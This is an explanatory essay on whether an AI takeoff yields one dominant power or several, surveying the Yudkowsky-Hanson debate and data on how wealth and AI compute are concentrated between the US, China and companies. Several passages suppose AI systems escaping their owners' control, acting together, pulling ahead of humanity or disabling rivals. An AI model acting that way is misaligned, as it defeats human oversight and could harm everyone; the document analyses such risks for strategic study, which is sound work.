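# How the concentration of wealth and AI computing capacity bears on whether one power or several emerge from an AI takeoff

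## What are unipolar and multipolar takeoffs?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is unipolar if one state, company, coalition or AI system ends up able to get its way against all others combined. It is multipolar if two or more actors keep enough power that none can overrule the others. Which happens may depend a good deal on who holds the money and the computer chips when the takeoff begins.

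Nobody has observed a full takeoff, so people study it through arguments, simple models and comparisons with older technologies. For a long time, most writers on the subject expected a single winner. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog essay that distinguishes futures with one ruling AI system from those with many of roughly equal power, notes that some authors argued for a single winner while others assumed it.

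### Takeoff and compute

The main reason to expect a takeoff is a feedback loop. For most of the field's history, humans did all the work of improving AI. If AI systems take over that work, better AI will produce more and better research, which will in turn produce better AI. People call this loop an intelligence explosion. Kaj Sotala, in a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), compares it to compound interest. If an investor spends the interest on a bond every year, the total interest collected grows linearly, y = mt. If the investor reinvests the interest, the investment grows in proportion to its current size, dy/dt = my, which makes the growth exponential. The loop can also stop early. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on itself, but it gets slightly faster once and then finds nothing more to improve.

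Compute is the computing capacity of specialised AI chips. Developers use it to train models (adjusting their internal numbers using huge amounts of data), try out new ideas, and run the finished product. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute behind notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, these amount to effective growth of more than tenfold a year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, add perhaps another factor of three. These estimates are rough. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval on growth in training compute ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

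Compute would also limit the number of researchers during a takeoff if those researchers are software, because each copy needs chips to run. Whoever has twice the chips could run roughly twice as many researchers. Human research effort, by contrast, grows by less than 5% a year. Chips also spread less easily than ideas. An algorithm can leak to a rival in an afternoon, but a chip stays in one building and is useful only to whoever controls access to it.

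### One power, several, and the cases in between

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can fend off every internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control major matters such as taxation and territory. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) devoted a chapter to the decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. An actor could have such an advantage without forming a singleton, because it could decline to use it. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group guide to that chapter, notes that Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of humans to form a singleton.

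Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether anything like a decisive strategic advantage has ever existed. One offered Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that European diseases and large numbers of local allies contributed much to those victories. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world while it alone had the atomic bomb. A sceptic pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have survived the loss of a few cities. That objection seems right, and it shows that even a monopoly on a frightening weapon may not meet the definition.

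Unipolar and multipolar are best treated as the ends of a range, because several plausible outcomes sit awkwardly between them.

A coalition that acts as one and can overrule everybody outside it produces a unipolar outcome. If its members can still leave and oppose it, the outcome is much less settled. Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, and perhaps a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats both single countries and trading blocs as possible winners.

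A world with two superpowers is multipolar if neither can overrule the other, though it may not seem multipolar to a small country that must obey both.

The number of AI systems doesn't determine whether a takeoff is unipolar or multipolar. A government that controls twenty AI systems is one actor, but a single AI model could outperform all of humanity and still leave power divided if its copies work for rival owners. Grace makes this point by asking whether the AI is a "strategic unit", and adds that new technologies usually end up under divided control. The copies would count as one actor if they escaped their owners' control and began to act together.

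### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had the classic argument over polarity on a blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called FOOM. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, according to a passage reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, though he allowed during the debate that his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years. "Local" is the important word for polarity because it meant that one project would improve itself so quickly that no others mattered any more.

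Hanson also thought growth might speed up enormously, but he doubted that one project could pull far ahead of the rest. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing together in 1968. This team was as well placed as anyone to pull ahead of the world through self-improving tools. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users.

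Yudkowsky replied that a team gains little from its own discoveries if most of the progress it relies on comes from outside. If a team makes only 1% of that progress and gets the other 99% from the outside world, a discovery that makes the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. Engelbart could not get far ahead of others because nearly everything he depended on came from elsewhere. An AI that did most of its own research would keep most of the gain and could use it to make the next improvement.

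Hanson thought that how much of the research one project could do for itself depended on whether AI advances through a few deep insights or through a mass of accumulated detail. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it only about a millionfold (2 to the power of 20), and he thought a takeover would need vastly more. If detail matters most, developers buy, copy and share it, and they all advance together. History also supported his view. He estimated that where farming arrived in Europe, Africa and Bali, the invading farmers supplied only 20% to 50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm too. Western Europe gained even less in descendants from starting the Industrial Revolution, though it gained more in income.

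The historical record is Hanson's best evidence, but Yudkowsky fairly objects that people with unchanged brains did all the inventing in each of those cases. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019), Daniel Kokotajlo made a different challenge, arguing that one project could end up on top without any sudden jump. Yudkowsky's and Hanson's pictures are also both dated in one respect. Yudkowsky imagined a small team of programmers and Hanson a broad market of developers, but training compute that multiplies several times over each year favours a limited number of very rich companies and states. These are far bigger than Engelbart's laboratory, and there are far fewer of them than there are participants in an ordinary industry.

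### Why it matters who wins

The fear about a unipolar outcome is that it could be both bad and permanent. When a state today adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. Bostrom pointed out that none of these remedies would work under a bad singleton, and that surveillance and other security technologies might keep one in place for ever. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence could easily disarm all its opponents and shut down their AI programmes. It adds that such a state might not remain internally stable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself.

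If several powers emerge, the dangers are instead arms races and wars in which each side has AI-designed weapons. Bostrom listed preventing such races among the advantages of a singleton, and he thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. But trying to create one could itself start a war. Hanson remarked that most people who believed a project might succeed in building an AI to take over the world would regard the plan as an act of war, however kind its makers said the AI would be.

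In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor an outcome with several powers. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single system wins, humanity has only that 10% chance of a winner that shares its values. In a large population of such systems, about a tenth will be on humanity's side and can bargain and form alliances. This argument assumes that each system's chance is independent of the others', but systems that different companies train by similar methods may well share the same faults. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that humans could become civilian casualties if the AIs fight one another. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even if no AI pulls ahead of the other AIs, all of them together might pull ahead of people.

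### Three ways concentration affects the outcome

The distribution of wealth and compute determines who could plausibly become dominant. In Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same reckoning, a company that spends a hundred billion dollars needs a 100-fold jump, and a country with a quarter of world output needs a threefold jump to match everyone else. (This counts only output and assumes the rest of the world's output stays constant.) Christiano thought a jump big enough for the small team was conceivable but unlikely. He also thought a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them without such a jump, if AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable thing in the economy. Ranking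 candidates by their share of GDP may therefore give a different result from ranking them by their share of compute.

Concentration also determines how many powers are party to any bargain. A deal between two powers is simpler because there is only one relationship to manage and each has only one rival to inspect, whereas ten powers form forty-five pairs and there are more chances for one of them to hold out or cheat. But a power with only one serious rival is also closer to outright victory, so it gives up more by signing a deal.

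The outcome also depends on how far behind the leader its followers start. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader wins outright if A < L + D, where A is the time the leading AI needs to prepare a disabling attack, L is a follower's lag, and D is the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. With made-up averages of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, a unipolar outcome is nearly certain. If the average lag falls to 15 and the average attack time rises to 30, the probability of a unipolar outcome drops to about 0.3%. More competing projects tend to mean a shorter lag, so having fewer competitors helps the leader.

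How long a lag lasts depends on how quickly secrets leak. Hanson expected leaks to keep rivals close. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks might stop once AIs do the research, because no human would then know enough to sell or steal the secrets. On that view, even a small nation could outgrow all the others if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and they did not attack it or cut off its trade.

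A single measure of concentration is not enough to determine which outcome these effects favor. Suppose three actors hold 45%, 45% and 10% of all compute in one world, and 60%, 20% and 20% in another. Economists commonly measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares, which gives similar results for the two worlds, 0.415 and 0.44. But in the first world nobody has a majority, and the smallest actor can give either of the others one by joining it, while in the second the leader has more compute than the other two combined.

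## How concentrated are wealth, AI computing capacity and the AI industry?

The actual distribution of AI computing capacity resembles the scenario in which one actor has more than all the others combined. About 72% of the capacity acquired since 2022 is in the United States, and about 10% is in China. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Wealth is spread much more evenly. The United States produces about 26% of world output, China about 17%, and all other countries together the remaining 57%. China leads on some other measures, including patents and the number of top researchers.

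### Wealth

In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected that world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the world produces in a year, would be $123.6 trillion in 2026. Only the United States and China would each account for more than 5% of it. Коваленко's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* lists the largest national totals from that projection, shown here with their shares of the world total: $31.8 trillion for the United States (25.7%), $20.7 trillion for China (16.7%), $5.3 trillion for Germany (4.3%), $4.5 trillion for India (3.6%) and $4.46 trillion for Japan (3.6%).

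These figures convert each currency at its market exchange rate. Many goods cost less in China than in the United States, so economists also compare countries at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. In StatisticsTimes' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026), which uses the same IMF data, the United States leads China by $11.2 trillion at market rates. After the adjustment, China leads by $11.7 trillion, and its economy is nearly 1.4 times the size of America's.

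The better measure depends on what a country wants to buy. Imported chips are priced in dollars, so market rates are better for estimating how many China could afford. Adjusted figures are a better guide to how many engineers, soldiers or power stations it can pay for at home. The calculations below use market rates, which probably understate what China could build for itself.

GDP shares also change slowly. The IMF projected 2026 growth of 4.16% for China and 2.10% for the United States. If both countries kept growing at those rates and the exchange rate did not change, China would take more than twenty years to match US GDP at market prices.

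### Where the chips are

The best estimate of how AI compute is divided between countries comes from a tracker launched in October 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. *Geopolitics of AI*, which gives the tracker's main result, reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips that China makes itself), and about 18% in other countries.

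Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of an H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. To convert another chip, Epoch divides the number of simple 8-bit calculations that chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

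Customs records can show where advanced AI chips go because almost all of these chips, whoever designs them, pass through Taiwan for packaging. This step turns a piece of silicon into a usable component. Chips bound for data centres elsewhere must then cross a border, and customs offices on both sides record the shipment. Chinese-made chips that stay in China don't appear in these records, so Epoch adds data on domestic production.

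Trade data can miscount AI compute. A chip may go to a factory in another country that builds it into a server, and the server may then cross one or two more borders. Counting both the chip and the server counts the same compute twice. Customs categories are also broad. According to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, which maps trade in these goods, the standard product codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs.

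Customs records also give values in dollars, and converting those into compute requires a price. Suppose a country imports $3 billion worth of AI servers. If they cost $30,000 per H100-equivalent, it has gained 100,000 H100-equivalents. If they cost $20,000, it has gained 150,000. (Both prices are invented, but real prices vary between chips too.)

The exporting and importing countries both record the same trade, so comparing their customs data can expose hidden trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

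The American share of AI computing capacity may still be rising. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report about Epoch's tracker, the United States accounted for 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. The report wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, so its figure is worth checking against others.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the first half of 2026 would account for about 37% of all the compute sold since 2022 (1 − 1/√2.5). If the American share was 78% in that half-year and 72% overall, it must have been about 68.5% before 2026. That is plausible and fits a rising trend. But the same news report also cites an earlier Epoch estimate that the United States had about 75% of "frontier" capacity at the end of 2025,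 which is rather higher than 68.5%. The 78% is probably about right, but it is less certain than the 72%.

China reportedly has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the compute. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, and counting chips would make China's share of compute look nearly twice as large as it is.

### The effective number of states

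Dividing one by the sum of the squared shares gives the effective number of actors, meaning how many equal-sized actors would be just as concentrated:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four actors have a quarter each, each squared share is 1/16, the squares add up to 1/4, and N is 4. If one of the four grows at the expense of the others, N falls, because squaring gives large shares more weight.

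For compute, the American share adds 0.72² = 0.518 to the sum of squares, and the Chinese share adds 0.10² = 0.010. If a single country held the other 18%, it would add 0.18² = 0.032, and N would be 1/0.561, or 1.78. If that 18% were spread thinly across a great many countries, it would add almost nothing, and N would be 1/0.528, or 1.89. N is therefore between about 1.8 and 1.9 states, however the remaining 18% is divided.

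The squares of the five largest GDP shares add up to 0.099. The remaining 46% of GDP belongs to countries whose economies are each smaller than Japan's. N would be 10.1 if all of these economies were tiny, and 8.7 if they were as large as possible, with twelve the size of Japan's and one a little smaller.

| | United States | China | Everyone else | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
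| GDP, 2026 (projected) | 26% | 17% | 57% | 8.7 to 10.1 |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.8 to 1.9 |

By this measure, compute is about five times as concentrated as GDP. Counting the European Union as one actor, with an economy roughly the size of China's, would lower the GDP figure to between seven and eight, still far above the figure for compute.

The effective number (N) is a good measure of how lopsided the distribution of compute is, but a poor one of how well the runner-up could compete. A value of 1.8 or 1.9 does not imply two nearly equal rivals. Two actors with 64% and 36% would also give 1.85, and the weaker would have more than half as much as the leader, whereas China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. N also hardly changes with China's share. If that share were 5% or 15% instead of 10%, and the American share stayed at 72%, N would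 still be between 1.7 and 1.9.

For that, it helps to compare each country's share of compute with its share of GDP. The American share of compute is 2.8 times its share of GDP. For China the ratio is 0.6, and for the rest of the world it is 0.3. China's economy is almost two-thirds the size of America's at market rates, so a shortage of money can't be the main reason why it has so much less compute. (American export controls are one obvious candidate.)

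How far ahead the United States is also depends heavily on which of the two measures is used. Its output would need roughly the threefold increase in Christiano's calculation to match that of all other countries combined, but it already has about 2.6 times as much compute as they do. The compute comparison treats everything on American soil as the property of one actor, though most of it belongs to a few competing companies.

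### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from another, and run AI models for a customer from a third. Each party has a different kind of power. The host government can regulate the data centre, cut off its electricity or seize it. The owner chooses who may rent the chips. The customer decides what to run on them while the contract lasts.

Several companies can stand between an AI computing cluster's developer and its user. Epoch AI's list of large clusters includes a site in Abilene, Texas, that the company Crusoe helped to develop. Under the listed plan, Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. The list also includes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with several American companies. The campus would be credited to the United Arab Emirates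 in a count by location, but much of it might be credited to the United States in a count by use.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found the same kind of mismatch across the AI supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of these, but Switzerland itself hosts only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to establish that a government is in control. Likewise, the US government has a good deal of legal power over American companies, but it doesn't necessarily direct what they do with their chips.

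A few American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre operations (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those come from chips that Google designed. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

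The 71% of the world's compute that these five companies own includes their data centres abroad but excludes all other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave. The 72% in the United States includes all chips located there, whoever owns them. American companies must therefore own more than 71% of the total, and some of the 18% outside the United States and China is theirs.

The effective number of states depends partly on how much of that 18% American companies own. If they owned half of it, and the United States controlled those chips in a crisis, the American share would rise to 81% and the effective number of states would fall to about 1.5. The assumption about a crisis could easily be wrong, though, because the host governments could take over the buildings.

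Owners also rent out or share much of their compute. Google divides its compute between its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Meta has no cloud business, but it uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, as well as to develop models. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether hyperscalers devote most of their compute to cloud customers, their own AI laboratories or their other products. OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the most capable models but own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch therefore tracks developers' use separately, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

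The share of compute a company owns can overstate how much it could use in a takeoff. Google owns a quarter of the world's compute, but it could not put all of it into AI research without shutting down its advertising systems and breaking its contracts with customers. It might do so anyway if the expected gain were large enough, and a company that owns its compute is in a better position to make that choice than one that rents it.

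Among states, the compute used to train AI models is even more concentrated than chip ownership. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train notable models. Other countries have 18% of the chips but use them mostly for other work, such as running models that American or Chinese developers have already trained. In a takeoff, those countries could redirect their hardware to research, but they might not have a frontier model of their own to run on it.

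### Why estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%

Epoch has published figures of about 5%, 10% and 15% for China. They differ mostly because they count different things.

Chinese companies owned 5% of compute at the end of 2025, according to sales data. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Customs and production data give a figure of 10%, which covers the compute that has ended up in China since 2022.

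Smuggling could explain most of the gap between these two estimates. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's compute, the total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million, and 5% of that is 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1 million gives 1.66 million, or a little over 8% of the world total. The low and high estimates give about 6.5% and 13%, so 10% is well within the range. The two estimates also cover different periods, so there is no reason to expect them to match exactly.

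Rented compute does not close this gap, because it is outside China and so neither figure includes it. Epoch AI notes that the American export controls in force when it published its smuggling estimate in April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to use data centres abroad. Even 10% may therefore be too low for estimating how much AI research Chinese companies can do, but an estimate of the compute China would keep if other countries cut it off should exclude rented compute.

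The 15% comes from an older and much less complete source. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the capacity of the AI clusters it knew about was in the United States and 15% was in China. But its list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries, gives March 2025 totals from the same list of 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China. If the American clusters were three-quarters of the total then too, China's share was only about 10%. The list isn't a reliable guide to China's actual share if new clusters, rounding or different rules for inclusion can change the figure by half in two months.

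Uneven coverage alone could produce a figure of 15% for China. Suppose the true shares are 72% for the United States, 10% for China and 18% for everyone else. If researchers found 15% of the American compute, 22% of the Chinese and 12% of the rest, China would make up 14.5% of what they had found. The data could also understate China's share. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese numbers in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds, because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

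The 10% figure is the best of the three for comparing the computing capacity located in each country, because it depends least on companies disclosing what they have. It is still an estimate, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered. It estimates the answer in two ways, by counting every chip China could have obtained and by working out how much compute its AI models must need.

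### Investment, revenue and researchers

Spending on new data centres is at least as lopsided as the existing stock of chips. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in one year, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year.

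At this scale, GDP starts to matter a great deal. $650 billion is about 2% of American GDP and 3% of Chinese GDP, but 12% of Germany's and 14% of India's. China could match the four American companies if it chose to and could buy enough chips. Germany or India would need something like a war economy to do so. A united Europe would have to spend about the same share of its GDP as China. Perhaps three blocs, the United States, China and Europe, therefore have the wealth to compete, though most of the chips are in the United States.

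Private investment in AI companies is also concentrated in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites 2024 estimates of $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. According to *US vs China*, the American figure rose to $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's.

These comparisons overstate the United States' lead, because the Chinese government funds much of what private investors fund in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Chinese government spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology at $900 billion over a decade. If only a third of that went to AI, it would be $30 billion a year, more than double China's private AI investment in 2025.

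Revenue matters too, because companies need it to keep buying chips once investors stop funding them. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

China does better on research. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese organisations employ about 37% of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32% for American ones, and could employ twice as many as American organisations by 2028 if the trend of the last decade continues. China also receives nearly 70% of all AI patents, and in 2022 it produced over 35% of the research papers in top journals, more than the United States or the European Union. The Council warns that having many patents doesn't prove a large impact. The figures for researchers are more impressive because they suggest that China has the people to run a frontier AI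 industry if it can get the chips.

The value of China's research talent may depend on how far the takeoff has gone. While humans do most of the research, a country with more good researchers can partly make up for having less compute. Once AI systems can do the work, the number of researchers will depend on the number of chips, so China's advantage in talent would shrink just as having fewer chips began to matter most. China's other major advantage, its power supply, should last longer. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and data centres will need power whether humans or AI systems do the research.

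### How far to trust the figures

The shares of compute are imprecise. Epoch AI's ownership figures are the middle estimates of a simulation that draws on company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. For Google's own chips, the confidence interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch also attributes a significant minority of the world's compute to "other" owners, and it counts many chips as soon as the manufacturer records a sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

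The H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak calculation speed, but running a large AI model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data. Epoch AI has built a second index that accounts for these factors, and reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If American buyers are getting more of the newest chips, their share measured in H100-equivalents probably understates their lead.

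Estimates of the world's total AI compute also differ. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. (China has three of the top 60.) These figures imply a total of about 44 million, but Epoch's growth rate, applied to the 20 million at the end of 2025, gives only about 34 million by that date. Sites still under construction may account for some of the difference. In any case, nearly three-quarters of the world's compute is outside these very large data centres, so a rival or an inspector who watched only them would miss most of it.

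The greatest uncertainty is how long these shares will last. New computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and if that pace holds, the total stock doubles equally fast. More than half of the AI compute that exists in December 2026 is therefore probably less than a year old, so the ownership figures for the end of 2025 don't cover it. If the United States received half of all new capacity from now on, its share of the total would fall from 72% to 61% in nine months and to 55.5% in eighteen. If it received 78%, its share would rise to 75% in nine months.

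## Can China close the gap in computing capacity?

China is unlikely to match American computing capacity before 2030. Its factories make too few AI chips, and the US government can restrict most of the other ways China gets them. Despite the shortage, Chinese AI models have stayed within months of American ones, so even a wide gap in compute might not leave the United States as the only power.

China buys some foreign chips legally, makes others itself, smuggles in restricted ones, and rents still more in other countries. In early 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how much compute came from each source:

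| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million, or 9% of a world total of about 20 million. That is close to the 10% that Epoch AI found from trade and production data. ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on the needs of China's AI models, also came to about 2.8 million. If the United States has 72% of the world's compute, it has about five times as much as Chinese companies can use.

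About two-thirds of China's total consists of chips that it bought, smuggled or rented from abroad, and these are mostly American designs.

### Legal imports

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rules covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed only the data exchange to get under the limit, and sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips they were based on. BIS restricted those too in October 2023.

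Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the calculating power of its contemporary, the H200, but it could move data in and out of memory very quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which amounts to 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates how useful the H20 is for running finished models, a task that depends heavily on memory speed and that the H20 arguably does better than an H100.

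Both countries have since changed their policies repeatedly. The Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but then China restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. Its performance is almost ten times the threshold in the export controls, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reported that H200 shipments had stalled awaiting approval. Large legal imports could narrow the gap quickly, but only if Washington and Beijing both allow them at the same time.

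### Chips made in China

Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones, is China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Other Chinese designers don't narrow the gap much, since ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Chinese-designed compute. On the American side, Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

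Huawei's most urgent problem is memory. An AI processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use the last of them in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made HBM, half use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers.

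With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch splits this gap into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028 China's memory factories should have cut the first factor to 11, but Nvidia's better processors will have raised the second to 9, leaving a gap of about 100-fold.

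China's processors lag because China cannot buy the machines used in the most advanced chip factories. These machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines that must print each layer in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips. Epoch expects TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC for the rest of the decade. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind.

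Huawei would still produce far less computing capacity than Nvidia in two scenarios Epoch considered in which China gets much more HBM. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, a purchase of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. If China instead expanded its HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about a seventh of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make two years earlier.

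Huawei does better at connecting chips. Its newest system links up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72, so Huawei can make up for weak chips by using more of them together. But links between distant chips in such a large system can become congested, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of the training of V4, which came out in April 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" could mean either the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, or the cheaper refinement afterwards.

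Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They found that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's capacity as 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The current figure implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million, which is more than all the chips that Huawei will make in 2026.

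Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese buyers want more than it can supply.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the flow of smuggled chips from both ends and reached a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million).

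The first estimate starts with the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted from legal supply chains or missing. Most of these come from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of all diverted chips. It then lowers the resulting total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and gets a median of 530,000. The second estimate is based on sales in the Chinese black market. Epoch multiplies the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, allows for buyers who don't use a middleman, and gets 700,000.

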